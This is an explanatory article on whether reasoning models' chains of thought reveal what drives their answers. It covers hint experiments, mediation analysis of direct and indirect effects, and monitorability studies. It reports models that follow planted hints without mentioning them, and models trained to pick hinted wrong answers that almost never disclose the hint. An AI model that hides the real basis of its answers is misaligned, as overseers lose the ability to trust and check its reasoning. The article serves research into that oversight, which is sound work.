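# When a reasoning model's chain of thought and its prompt push the answer in opposite directions

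## What are the two routes from a prompt to a reasoning model's answer?

A language model is a program that continues a user's prompt, which can hold a question, instructions, documents or worked examples. It writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called these steps a "chain of thought" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and showed that they can help. In their opening example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. The model answered 27 when it replied at once, and 9, the correct number, when it first wrote out the subtraction and addition.

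Wei and colleagues got the model to write out its steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, don't need these examples because their developers trained them to reason at length before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as rewarding the final answer and shaping the chain of thought only indirectly, by how much it helps the model reach that answer. The model writes its reasoning between special markers, then gives its answer.

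When a reasoning model writes its answer, it can draw on both the prompt and its own reasoning, so the reasoning may not fully explain the answer.

### Why the prompt still counts after the reasoning

When the model starts its final answer, its input is the prompt, followed by the chain of thought and the marker that closes it. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which compute each new token using attention, a weighted look back over the earlier tokens. An answer token can therefore draw on the prompt as well as on the chain of thought.

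*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) writes this out for a single attention step, in a simplified setting. Rearranged, its equation is a weighted average:

output = (1 − μ) × (attention over question and answer tokens) + μ × (attention over reasoning tokens)

Here μ is the share of attention weight on the reasoning. If μ is less than 1, some weight remains for the question and any part of the answer the model has already written.

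*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the answer tokens attend to the prompt and to the reasoning in three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on its outputs. On mathematics problems, the answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning and rather little to the question and instructions. The researchers point out that attention to the question may have been low partly because the questions were short and far from the answer. Because attention is a poor measure of influence, they also altered the models' internal activity at key reasoning tokens, and this could flip the answer.

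How much the model attends to the question while answering also varies from run to run. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) tracked attention over the first 32 answer tokens of one such distilled model on school mathematics. At 22 of those positions, the model attended significantly more to the original question in runs that ended in a wrong answer than in runs that ended in a right one.

### Direct and indirect effects

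A detail in the prompt can affect the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, treated the reasoning as a mediator, a term from causal statistics for a variable that passes on part of a cause's effect. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, described the effect of hints in the same way. A hint is anything added to a prompt that points to one answer, such as a stated opinion, marked examples or metadata.

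Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Mars. Metadata that someone has inserted above the question gives the answer as C. The chain of thought compares the rotation periods, just under ten hours for Jupiter and a little over ten and a half for Saturn, and reaches B, but the model's final answer is C.

The obvious reading is that the metadata reached the answer directly and overrode the reasoning. That may be right, but one transcript cannot establish it. The model might have answered C without the metadata, through some slip at the end. To learn what the metadata did, one has to compare runs. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the prompt changes and the chain of thought stays fixed. The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays fixed and the chain of thought gives way to the one that the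 changed prompt produced. The total effect is the change when the prompt changes and the model writes its reasoning accordingly. (The formulas come in the next section.)

A hint can take the indirect route without being mentioned in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways this could happen. The hint might cause a glaring logical error or a slight bias that builds up sentence by sentence, and it might act early, when the model frames the question, or late, when it weighs the evidence. In the planet example, the metadata could lead the model to misremember Saturn's rotation period, which would look like an honest mistake in the chain of thought.

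### Three ways for prompt and reasoning to come apart

The title of this subject, a prompt and a chain of thought that push in opposite directions, fits three different situations.

In the first case, called opposed effects, a single hint has a direct and an indirect effect with opposite signs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model picks C in 20% of runs on the plain question. If the metadata is added but the old reasoning is kept, the model picks C in 60% of runs. If the plain question is instead paired with the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the metadata, it picks C in 10%. The metadata then pushes the answer towards C directly, but away from C through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava measured negative indirect effects for the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B with metadata hints, on both of the question sets they tried.

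To build a crossed pairing, an experimenter takes a chain of thought that the model wrote for one prompt, joins it to another prompt, and lets the model answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) did this with a question about where the comedian Jimmy Fallon was born. They edited a passage so that it gave a different birthplace, had a model reason from the edited version, and then put the original passage back before the model answered, so that the passage and the reasoning disagreed.

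A hint backfires when it shifts the model's final answer away from the option the hint favours, regardless of how the model reached that answer. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, give an example in which a DeepSeek model must save either five young people or six old ones. By default it saved the old. When the prompt urged it to save the old, it chose the young in six of eight trials.

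These are easy to mix up, partly because the transcripts can look the same. When metadata pointing to C is followed by reasoning for B, the model may have written that reasoning after seeing the metadata, or an experimenter may have spliced it in from another run. If it was spliced in, the disagreement doesn't show how the metadata affects the model's reasoning, because the model wrote that reasoning without seeing the metadata. Measuring direct and indirect effects also requires crossed pairings (the hinted prompt with the unhinted reasoning, and the reverse), so the method and the finding tend to appear in the same paper.

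The two effects can be opposed without the hint backfiring. In the invented numbers above, the direct pull may well be stronger, in which case the metadata moves the answer towards C as intended. A hint can also backfire when there is no chain of thought to oppose the prompt. Blandfort and colleagues often saw this in GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

### Faithfulness, completeness and monitorability

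Three terms describe how good a chain of thought is as evidence about the model. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Completeness is how many of the factors that influenced the answer appear in the stated reasoning. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought.

The planet example shows why one word is not enough to describe a chain of thought. If the metadata caused the answer, the chain of thought is incomplete because it omits the metadata. It also poorly explains why the model said C, although the steps towards B may match what the model computed up to that point. An observer can easily tell that something outside the stated reasoning decided the answer, because the reasoning ends at B, but cannot tell from the text what that was.

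Monitorability therefore depends on what the observer is looking for. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that it also depends on who the observer is. They count a behaviour as monitorable by a given class of monitors only if a monitor of that class beats a simple baseline on cases it has not seen. They add that a company's summary of the reasoning may leave out hesitations and self-corrections that appear in the raw text. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by whether the chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and monitorability by whether a monitor can recover one specific property of the behaviour.

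### How the question arose

Two experiments from 2023 took opposite approaches. In one, Miles Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt by planting hints that swayed the answer, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned them. Chua and Evans (2025) recount in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that models of that time, such as GPT-3.5, did badly on this test, writing justifications that left out the hints.

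Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the question the same and changed the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots. They worked mostly with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model that predates today's reasoning models. How much its answers depended on the reasoning varied widely by task. Adding the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, because the model could answer most of those from the prompt alone.

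A model that reacts to changes in its chain of thought may be copying the final line rather than following the argument. In a later experiment, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) kept every correct step of a solution and replaced only the last sentence with a wrong answer. Mistral-7B gave that wrong answer 98% of the time and Qwen3-14B 48% of the time.

In April 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the hint test to reasoning models. They asked the model each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, confirmed that the hints affected the answers, and looked for any mention of the hint in the chain of thought. The hints, some correct and some deliberately wrong, included a Stanford professor's opinion, fake metadata, and a note telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

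Averaged over the types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorised-access note, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than the others, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a published case similar to the planet example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to the plain question but C when metadata pointed to C, and its reasoning never mentioned the metadata.

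The researchers also trained Claude to rely more on its chain of thought when solving hard mathematics and coding problems. The mention rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Separately, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In some of those chains of thought, the model worked towards the correct option and then switched to the hinted one without giving a reason.

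Anthropic acknowledges that the test used contrived scenarios and questions easy enough that the models may not have needed a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model might be unable to use a hint without writing about it.

Chua and Evans ran a similar test earlier in 2025 and drew a more hopeful conclusion because they compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. They looked only at questions where a hint had switched the answer to the hinted option, and had a second model judge whether the chain of thought described the hint's influence rather than merely repeated the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model built on the same base. No non-reasoning model scored above 13% on that hint.

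One of their transcripts, from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, is almost the same as the planet example, except that the model states why its answer differs from the option its reasoning favours. The question asks which culture built temple mounds. The model reasons that the Mississippian fits best, notes that the professor chose the Hohokam, decides to respect the professor's choice, and answers Hohokam.

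The 59% and 39% figures for DeepSeek-R1 are compatible because the higher one is for a single hint that the model mentions fairly readily. In the same study, R1's rate was 25% when black squares marked the hinted options and close to zero when the user asked whether it was sure. Rates also depend on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three classifiers score the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The choice of model matters more. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version of the Anthropic test on twelve models with publicly available weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The order of models within one study is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

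Researchers still dispute whether an unmentioned hint makes a chain of thought unfaithful or only incomplete. The hint test also has a more basic limit, because it records only whether the answer changed and whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. If the metadata had led the model to misremember Saturn's rotation period and so argue for C, the test would record a switch to C with no mention of the hint. It would record the same result if the reasoning had ended at B and the model had taken C straight from the prompt.

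## How can the effect of the prompt be separated from the effect of the reasoning?

An experimenter can measure a hint's direct and indirect effects with two prompts and two chains of thought. The model answers the question once with the hint and once without it. The experimenter then pairs each prompt with each chain of thought and has the model write only the final answer for each of the four combinations.

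### The two-by-two design

Zaman and Srivastava write x for the plain prompt and x_h for the same prompt with the hint added. The model's reasoning is c when it was written after x, and c_h when it was written after x_h. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model picks the hinted option given prompt x followed by reasoning c, and likewise for the other combinations. Ordinary runs give p(x, c) and p(x_h, c_h), while p(x, c_h) and p(x_h, c) are crossed pairings, in which each prompt is followed by the reasoning written after the other.

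- Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- Indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)
- Total effect = p(x_h, c_h) − p(x, c)
- Interaction = total effect − direct effect − indirect effect = p(x_h, c_h) − p(x_h, c) − p(x, c_h) + p(x, c)

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the first three. Robins and Greenland had already defined "pure" direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Pearl renamed them "natural", as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts.

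The indirect effect was harder to define than the direct effect. A researcher can isolate the direct effect by holding the intermediate step fixed, but there is no variable to hold fixed that would block the direct route and leave the indirect one open. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. His solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they were on the drug. Any change in the patient's condition must then come from the aspirin. For a language model, the hint corresponds to the drug and the reasoning corresponds to the aspirin.

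### A worked example

This example reuses the planet question, with metadata pointing to C, and gives new invented numbers for the probability that the model answers C.

| | Reasoning written without the hint (c) | Reasoning written with the hint (c_h) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (x) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Hinted prompt (x_h) | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The direct effect is 0.60 − 0.10 = +0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, so they have opposite signs. The total effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = +0.35, so the metadata moves the answer towards C overall. The direct and indirect effects add up to +0.44, and the interaction is the remaining −0.09 needed to reach the total.

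The −0.09 arises because the reasoning has a larger effect when the metadata is present. Under the plain prompt, replacing c with c_h lowers the probability of C by 0.06. Under the hinted prompt, the same replacement lowers it by 0.15, from 0.60 to 0.45, which is 0.09 more.

Either drop can reasonably be called the effect of the reasoning. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the drop without the treatment the "pure" indirect effect and the drop with it the "total" indirect effect. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from hinted back to plain. Here that reverse indirect effect is +0.15, so the total effect is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect when the system is linear, but there is no reason to expect a language model to be linear.

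In an extreme case, the prompt and the reasoning affect the answer only in combination. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so their separate effects are both zero although the treatment works. Something similar could happen with a chain of thought that ends "go with whatever the metadata lists". Under a plain prompt, that sentence would have no metadata to refer to, and the metadata might have no effect when placed above the old reasoning. In that case, the model would answer C only when given both the hinted prompt and the hinted reasoning.

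*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the same four-term expression "mediated interaction", which is VanderWeele's name for it. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) observe that statisticians often treat it as a nuisance and argue that it can carry clinical information. It also matters for hints, because Zaman and Srivastava's formulas for the direct and indirect effects use only three of the four cells, and those three are not enough to calculate how much the reasoning counteracted the hint in the run where the model saw it.

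### Probabilities or log-odds

Pearl measures effects as differences but notes that ratios would also work. The choice matters when some of the probabilities are close to zero.

The usual alternative to probability is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It suits language models because they convert a score for each possible token into a probability. Adding a fixed amount to the hinted option's score adds the same amount to its log-odds, whatever its starting probability. The same increase in score changes the probability a lot near 0.5 but very little near 0 or 1.

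| | In probability | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | +0.50 | +2.60 |
| Indirect effect (plain prompt) | −0.06 | −0.98 |
| Same swap under the hinted prompt | −0.15 | −0.61 |
| Interaction | −0.09 | +0.37 |
| Total effect | +0.35 | +2.00 |

The reasoning lowers the probability of C more when the metadata is present, but it lowers the log-odds of C more when the metadata is absent. So the same data give the interaction opposite signs on the two scales, and a statement like "the hint makes the model's reasoning resist more" means little without a stated scale.

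Switching from probability to log-odds never changes the sign of the direct or indirect effect on a single question, because each effect compares just two cells and the cell with the higher probability always has the higher log-odds. The switch can change the sign of an effect averaged over many questions. Suppose the hinted reasoning raises the probability of the hinted option from 0.50 to 0.60 on one question and lowers it from 0.05 to 0.01 on another. The average indirect effect is +0.03 in probability and about −0.62 in log-odds.

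A low starting probability also limits how negative an indirect effect can be. A probability cannot fall below zero, so the indirect effect cannot be lower than −p(x, c). In the worked example the limit is −0.10, and the indirect effect of −0.06 is more than half of that. If C had started at 0.01, reasoning that ruled it out completely would have had an indirect effect of only −0.01, whereas reasoning that made C certain would have had one of +0.99.

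In hint experiments, the hinted option tends to start with a low probability by design. Zaman and Srivastava draw it at random from the options the model did not choose on the plain question, so that any switch to it is visible. The hinted option therefore often has very little probability to lose. This makes the negative indirect effects they measured for Qwen-3-32B harder to dismiss as small, because a few questions with a large positive effect could easily have outweighed them in the average.

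### When opposed effects cancel

Pearl's paper uses an older example of opposed effects, from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which raises that risk. The pill's overall effect therefore depends on how likely women are to become pregnant without it. Pearl regards the direct effect as more stable because it reflects biology and does not vary with marital status.

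Statisticians have long used the term "suppression" for cases where the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Zhao and colleagues proposed the name "competitive mediation" in 2010, according to *Total-Effect Test May Erroneously Reject So-Called "Full" or "Complete" Mediation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). When the two effects have the same sign, the mediation is called "complementary".

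The argument over names came with a dispute about whether to test the total effect first. Under a widely used procedure that Baron and Kenny published in 1986, researchers began with this test and stopped if the effect was not significant, on the grounds that there was nothing to explain. But two strong effects with opposite signs can leave a total close to zero. Han and colleagues describe a real data set from the 2010 paper in which the indirect path was strong and the total effect was not significant. They also report a proof that, in ordinary least-squares regression, testing the total effect is redundant when both effects are significant and have the same sign.

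Hint tests that count only switched answers, such as Chua and Evans's, apply much the same filter. This makes sense for testing whether a model acknowledges an influence, but it also excludes every question on which the hint pushed the model toward a different answer and the reasoning brought it back to the original one.

The total effect can be zero even when the prompt and the reasoning both have large effects. Suppose p(x_h, c_h) in the worked example is 0.10 and the other three cells are unchanged. The total effect is now zero, and an observer who compared the two ordinary runs would conclude that the model had ignored the metadata. Yet the direct effect is still +0.50, and under the hinted prompt the new reasoning lowers the probability of C by 0.50. The indirect effect, measured under the plain prompt, is still only −0.06. Almost all of the cancelling is in the interaction (−0.44),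 which is a good reason to report all four cells.

### What the design takes for granted

These effects are hard to estimate in patients. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions that Pearl's method needs with ordinary data. Three require that no unmeasured factor distorts the links between treatment, intermediate step and outcome. The fourth concerns what would have happened to the same person in two situations that cannot both occur, such as taking the drug and not taking it. Pearl notes that testing the same people under both conditions is rarely feasible.

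Most of this difficulty disappears with a language model, because the experimenter chooses the prompt, can rerun the model from the same starting point, and can combine any prompt with any text. The experimenter can therefore directly test the crossed pairings that a medical researcher has to infer, although this replaces the old assumptions with different ones.

In the crossed pairings, the chain of thought has to fit its new prompt. If c_h contains the sentence "the metadata lists C" and is pasted under a prompt with no metadata, the model may treat the sentence as an error and discount what follows, or it may treat the sentence itself as a hint. Either way, p(x, c_h) no longer isolates the original hint's effect on the argument. Zaman and Srivastava reduce this problem by applying the analysis to chains of thought that do not mention the hint. Even then, pasting a chain of thought under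 a different prompt may change how the model processes the text.

Holding the chain of thought fixed keeps only its words the same. The model processes those words differently when the prompt changes, because the reasoning tokens draw on the prompt just as the answer tokens do. If the metadata makes the model give more weight to a doubtful remark about Saturn halfway through c, the design includes that in the direct effect, even though the influence passes through the reasoning text.

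One c and one c_h may also differ for reasons unrelated to the hint, because a reasoning model that samples its output can write quite different chains of thought for the same prompt. For this analysis, Zaman and Srivastava used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This makes the result repeatable, but the single path it produces may not be typical of what the model writes when it samples.

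Suppose an experimenter estimates each cell of the worked example from 100 independent runs, each with a fresh chain of thought. The 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.11 for the direct effect of +0.50, which is clearly distinguishable from zero. It is roughly ±0.07 for the indirect effect of −0.06 and ±0.15 for the interaction of −0.09, so neither of these can be distinguished from zero. Reading the answer token's probability directly from the model, as Zaman and Srivastava do, removes the noise from sampling the answer but not the noise from sampling the reasoning. Sampling 100 answers from one chain of thought does not reduce the noise from the reasoning either.

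When effects are averaged over questions, a positive direct effect and a negative indirect effect can come from different questions. For example, the metadata might act only directly on half of the questions, and only by steering the reasoning away from C on the other half. To show that the hint had opposed effects on a single question, the experimenter has to sample that question repeatedly and report its results separately.

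### The first measurements across many models

*Making Reasoning Matter* applied Pearl's analysis to the chains of thought of twelve models, which the researchers believed no one had done before. None was a reasoning model in today's sense. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each question, rather than adding a hint, and then removed the poor rewrites by hand. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?" Each version of a question came with its own reasoning.

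They scored both effects as lost accuracy compared with the original question and its own reasoning. A positive indirect effect therefore means the model did worse when given the reasoning for the other question, as expected of a model that uses its reasoning. These signs are not comparable with those in the worked example, where positive means towards the hinted option.

The results varied widely by model and task. On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT lost 56.3 percentage points when it received the reasoning for a different problem, and 1.0 point when the problem changed but the reasoning stayed the same. GPT-4 lost 21.0 and 30.0 points, respectively. On a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, GPT-4 had the larger indirect effect, 40.0 against 15.3.

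GPT-4's lower figure in mathematics shows a problem with crossed pairings. The researchers found from its answers that it treated the swapped steps as mistaken and then solved the problem correctly. A small indirect effect can therefore come from a model that checks its reasoning against the question, as well as from one that ignores its reasoning.

For a second comparison, they gave all twelve models reasoning that GPT-4 had written. In mathematics, Llama-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points. Its chat version, which was further trained on human preferences, had an indirect effect of 1.4 points and a direct effect of 36.7. The researchers suggest that such training may make models rely less on their reasoning. Their results support this only weakly, since ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna, which they place in the same training category, had indirect effects of 57.8 and 45.1 points.

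The chat version of Llama also had the table's only negative indirect effect, −2.3 points alongside a direct effect of +8.6 points, on a task about judging causes. This result is too weak to count as an early example of opposed effects, because the reasoning was not the model's own and the researchers describe the smaller models' performance on that task as nearly random.

### Testing for a causal structure

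In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether each part of the input affects the answer at all, and sorted models by which parts do. For reasoning models, they split the chain of thought into the long thinking stage and the tidier steps that the model writes after it.

To test the reasoning, they replaced one of these parts with randomised reasoning and kept everything else constant. To test the prompt, they kept the reasoning constant and added a biased remark of the form "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. This second test measures a direct effect in Pearl's sense, with accuracy as the outcome. A significance test then decided whether each influence counted as present, which gave four possible structures:

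- Causal chain: the reasoning affects the answer and the biased remark does not. The researchers regard this as the ideal.
- Common cause: the remark affects the answer and the reasoning does not, so the reasoning is more like an explanation after the fact.
- Full connection: both affect the answer.
- Isolation: neither does, as if the model had memorised the answer.

For example, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on three-digit multiplication fell from 0.990 to 0.988 with random thinking, 0.652 with random steps and 0.982 with the biased remark. Only the drop to 0.652 was significant, so the researchers classed this case as a causal chain.

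Five reasoning models, each tested on six tasks, produced a causal chain in 63% of cases, compared with 30% for five other language models. The training method seemed to matter more than the presence of a thinking stage. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, produced a causal chain in 83% of cases. The three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 50%, the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model.

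These categories are coarser than the percentages suggest, because statistical significance depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the effect. On a logic test with 204 questions, random reasoning cut GPT-4's accuracy by 7.1% in relative terms, but the researchers recorded no influence. On 500 addition problems, the biased remark cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 1.8%, which they recorded as an influence, moving the case out of the ideal category.

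The method cannot detect opposed effects either. Randomising the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it, but finding out which way the hint pushes the answer through the reasoning requires the reasoning that the model writes after seeing the hint. Fu and colleagues also expected every intervention to lower accuracy, and set any effect in the other direction to zero. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one set of logic questions rose from 0.807 to 0.812 after the misleading remark, and they recorded the effect as zero. That rise is small enough to be chance, but they would have recorded a large rise as zero too.

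## What did the study that found opposed effects do and find?

Zaman and Srivastava wanted to know whether a chain of thought that never mentions a hint can still pass on the hint's influence, and for most models they found that it can. The first version of their paper, from December 2025, included no reasoning models because they had limited computing power. The revised version, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, added two larger models. One of these, the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, produced the negative indirect effects, which they had not been looking for.

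### Hints, models and questions

The researchers used three hints. The professor hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular option. The metadata hint gave the answer in XML, a format of labelled fields meant for software. For the black-squares hint, the prompt began with four solved examples in which black squares marked the correct option, and black squares then marked the hinted option in the question itself.

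Three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and gemma-3-4b) answered 2,376 school science questions from ARC-Easy, 500 science questions from OpenbookQA and 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, a large model without special reasoning training, answered only the OpenbookQA and StrategyQA questions.

The researchers used gpt-oss-20b as a judge to classify whether each chain of thought acknowledged that the hint had influenced the answer. This judge was weak. On 100 cases the researchers labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 80% of the time, but it identified only 31% of the chains of thought that acknowledged the hint's influence.

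The mediation analysis, which estimates the direct and indirect effects, seems to have used a stricter, word-based filter. With the professor hint on OpenbookQA, the judge classified 55 of Qwen's chains of thought as not acknowledging the hint, but the researchers left this combination out of the mediation analysis because every chain of thought contained words related to the hint. A chain of thought can mention the professor without crediting the professor with the answer, so the two filters can give very different counts.

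### Reasoning can carry a hint without mentioning it

With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for gemma-3-4b on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA.

The pattern was clearer with the other two hints. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that this is because the metadata contains the explicit answer, so the model can copy it and write a justification, whereas the squares are subtle enough that the model still needs its reasoning to reach an answer.

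One of the study's examples shows a metadata hint affecting the answer through the reasoning. The question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate. Without the hint, the chain of thought says that the path must be complete, and the model answers "closed". With the hint, the chain of thought says that the path must be unobstructed, and the model answers "open" without ever mentioning the metadata.

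Some of the positive indirect effects might have appeared even if the hint had no influence. The hinted option is always one that the model did not choose after its original reasoning, so replacing that reasoning with any other chain of thought gives the model another chance to choose it.

Suppose a model answers "yes" after nine out of ten of its chains of thought, whatever the prompt, and the hint is always the opposite of its first answer. When the first answer is "yes", which happens nine times in ten, a fresh chain of thought leads to the hinted "no" with probability 0.1. When the first answer is "no", a fresh chain leads to the hinted "yes" with probability 0.9. The average probability of the hinted answer after fresh reasoning is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with roughly zero after the original reasoning. The indirect effect would be +0.18 even though the hint did nothing.

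Greedy decoding doesn't remove this problem, because any added text can change the model's output. The black-squares hint may be especially prone to this because it adds four whole examples. Two of the paper's four published examples could be ordinary second attempts. In one, the model first says that the elements to the right of the zigzag line in the periodic table are metals, but with black squares in the prompt it correctly says nonmetals and gases. In the other, it first concludes that fossilised wood in Arizona is evidence of an ancient desert, but with the professor hint it correctly says forest.

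One could check this by adding metadata that names no answer and measuring its indirect effect, but the formulas for the direct and indirect effects don't include this comparison. Still, the bias makes indirect effects look more positive than they are, so it can't explain a negative one.

### The exception

With the metadata hint, Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect on both StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. That is, when the model was given the plain question, the reasoning it had written with the hint present made the hinted option less likely, on average, than its original reasoning did. The paper shows the effect sizes only as bars without printed values, so they can only be estimated by eye.

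The metadata still led Qwen to switch to the hinted option on 173 of the 229 StrategyQA questions and 156 of the 500 OpenbookQA questions. If the indirect effect was negative, the metadata must have acted directly, or in combination with the reasoning, strongly enough to outweigh that effect.

The StrategyQA result is easy to interpret because each question has only two possible answers, and the hinted answer is always the opposite of the model's original one. Reasoning that makes the hinted answer less likely therefore normally makes the original answer more likely. On average, Qwen's reasoning seems to have supported its original answer more strongly after the prompt included metadata contradicting that answer, but Qwen often gave the metadata's answer anyway.

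The professor hint did not produce this result. With that hint, Qwen's indirect effect on StrategyQA was significantly different from zero and presumably positive, since the researchers describe only the metadata results as negative. Qwen's results can't be compared on OpenbookQA because the word filter left no cases there. Llama-3.3-70B had significant indirect effects with the professor hint on both question sets. It followed the metadata on 488 of the 500 OpenbookQA questions, and the researchers report no reversal for it with metadata.

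### Replacing the reasoning with three dots

Zaman and Srivastava also ran a version of the test in which Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots. They kept the hinted prompt, put a single "..." in place of the whole chain of thought, and checked whether the answer changed. They ran this only on cases where the model had switched to the hinted option and the judge had found no acknowledgement of the hint. The results for Qwen-3-32B were:

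| Hint | Question set | Switched to the hinted option | Answer changed with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | StrategyQA | 143 of 229 | 13 of 110 (12%) |
| Professor | OpenbookQA | 84 of 500 | 31 of 55 (56%) |
| Metadata | StrategyQA | 173 of 229 | 0 of 160 (0%) |
| Metadata | OpenbookQA | 156 of 500 | 36 of 146 (25%) |
| Black squares | StrategyQA | 52 of 229 | 24 of 51 (47%) |
| Black squares | OpenbookQA | 65 of 500 | 47 of 65 (72%) |

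In the dots test, where Qwen had no reasoning to read, it gave the hinted answer in all 160 metadata cases on StrategyQA and in 110 of 146 on OpenbookQA. The prompt alone was usually enough, which fits the large direct effects that the mediation analysis found for metadata. The pattern was even stronger for Llama-3.3-70B, which changed its answer in only one of 659 metadata cases across the two question sets. With black squares, the prompt alone was usually not enough, which also agrees with the mediation analysis.

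The 36 changed answers on OpenbookQA are some evidence against the idea that Qwen's reasoning opposed the metadata. In those cases the model chose the hinted option with its reasoning present and switched to another when the reasoning was removed, so the reasoning apparently supported the hinted option. The average indirect effect can still be negative if the reasoning worked against the hint on enough other questions. It is also possible that the reasoning supported the hinted option only when the prompt included the metadata. The indirect effect would not capture that support, because it is measured with the plain prompt.

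The zero on StrategyQA doesn't show that the reasoning had no influence. Every case in the test starts from the hinted answer, so removing reasoning that pushed against the hint leaves the answer unchanged, just as removing irrelevant reasoning would.

The dots test left out the questions where Qwen did not follow the metadata (344 in OpenbookQA and 56 in StrategyQA), which are the ones to check for such opposition. If Qwen followed the metadata on many of these questions once dots replaced its reasoning, that would be good evidence that the reasoning had been counteracting the hint.

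Another study gives some reason to distrust tests that remove the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two reasoning models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The researchers then blocked the answer from drawing on the chain of thought and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted. They expected a larger shift in Qwen3-8B because it acknowledged hints more often, but the shift was smaller. This is a reason for caution about ranking models by how much they change without their reasoning, although Zaman and Srivastava would object to using acknowledgement as the standard. It matters less for the result of 0 in 160, which is a count of answers.

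### Does the reasoning suppress the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that in reasoning models the chain of thought may play a "suppressive role" when hints are implicit. This is a natural reading of a negative indirect effect, but several features of the experiment allow other readings.

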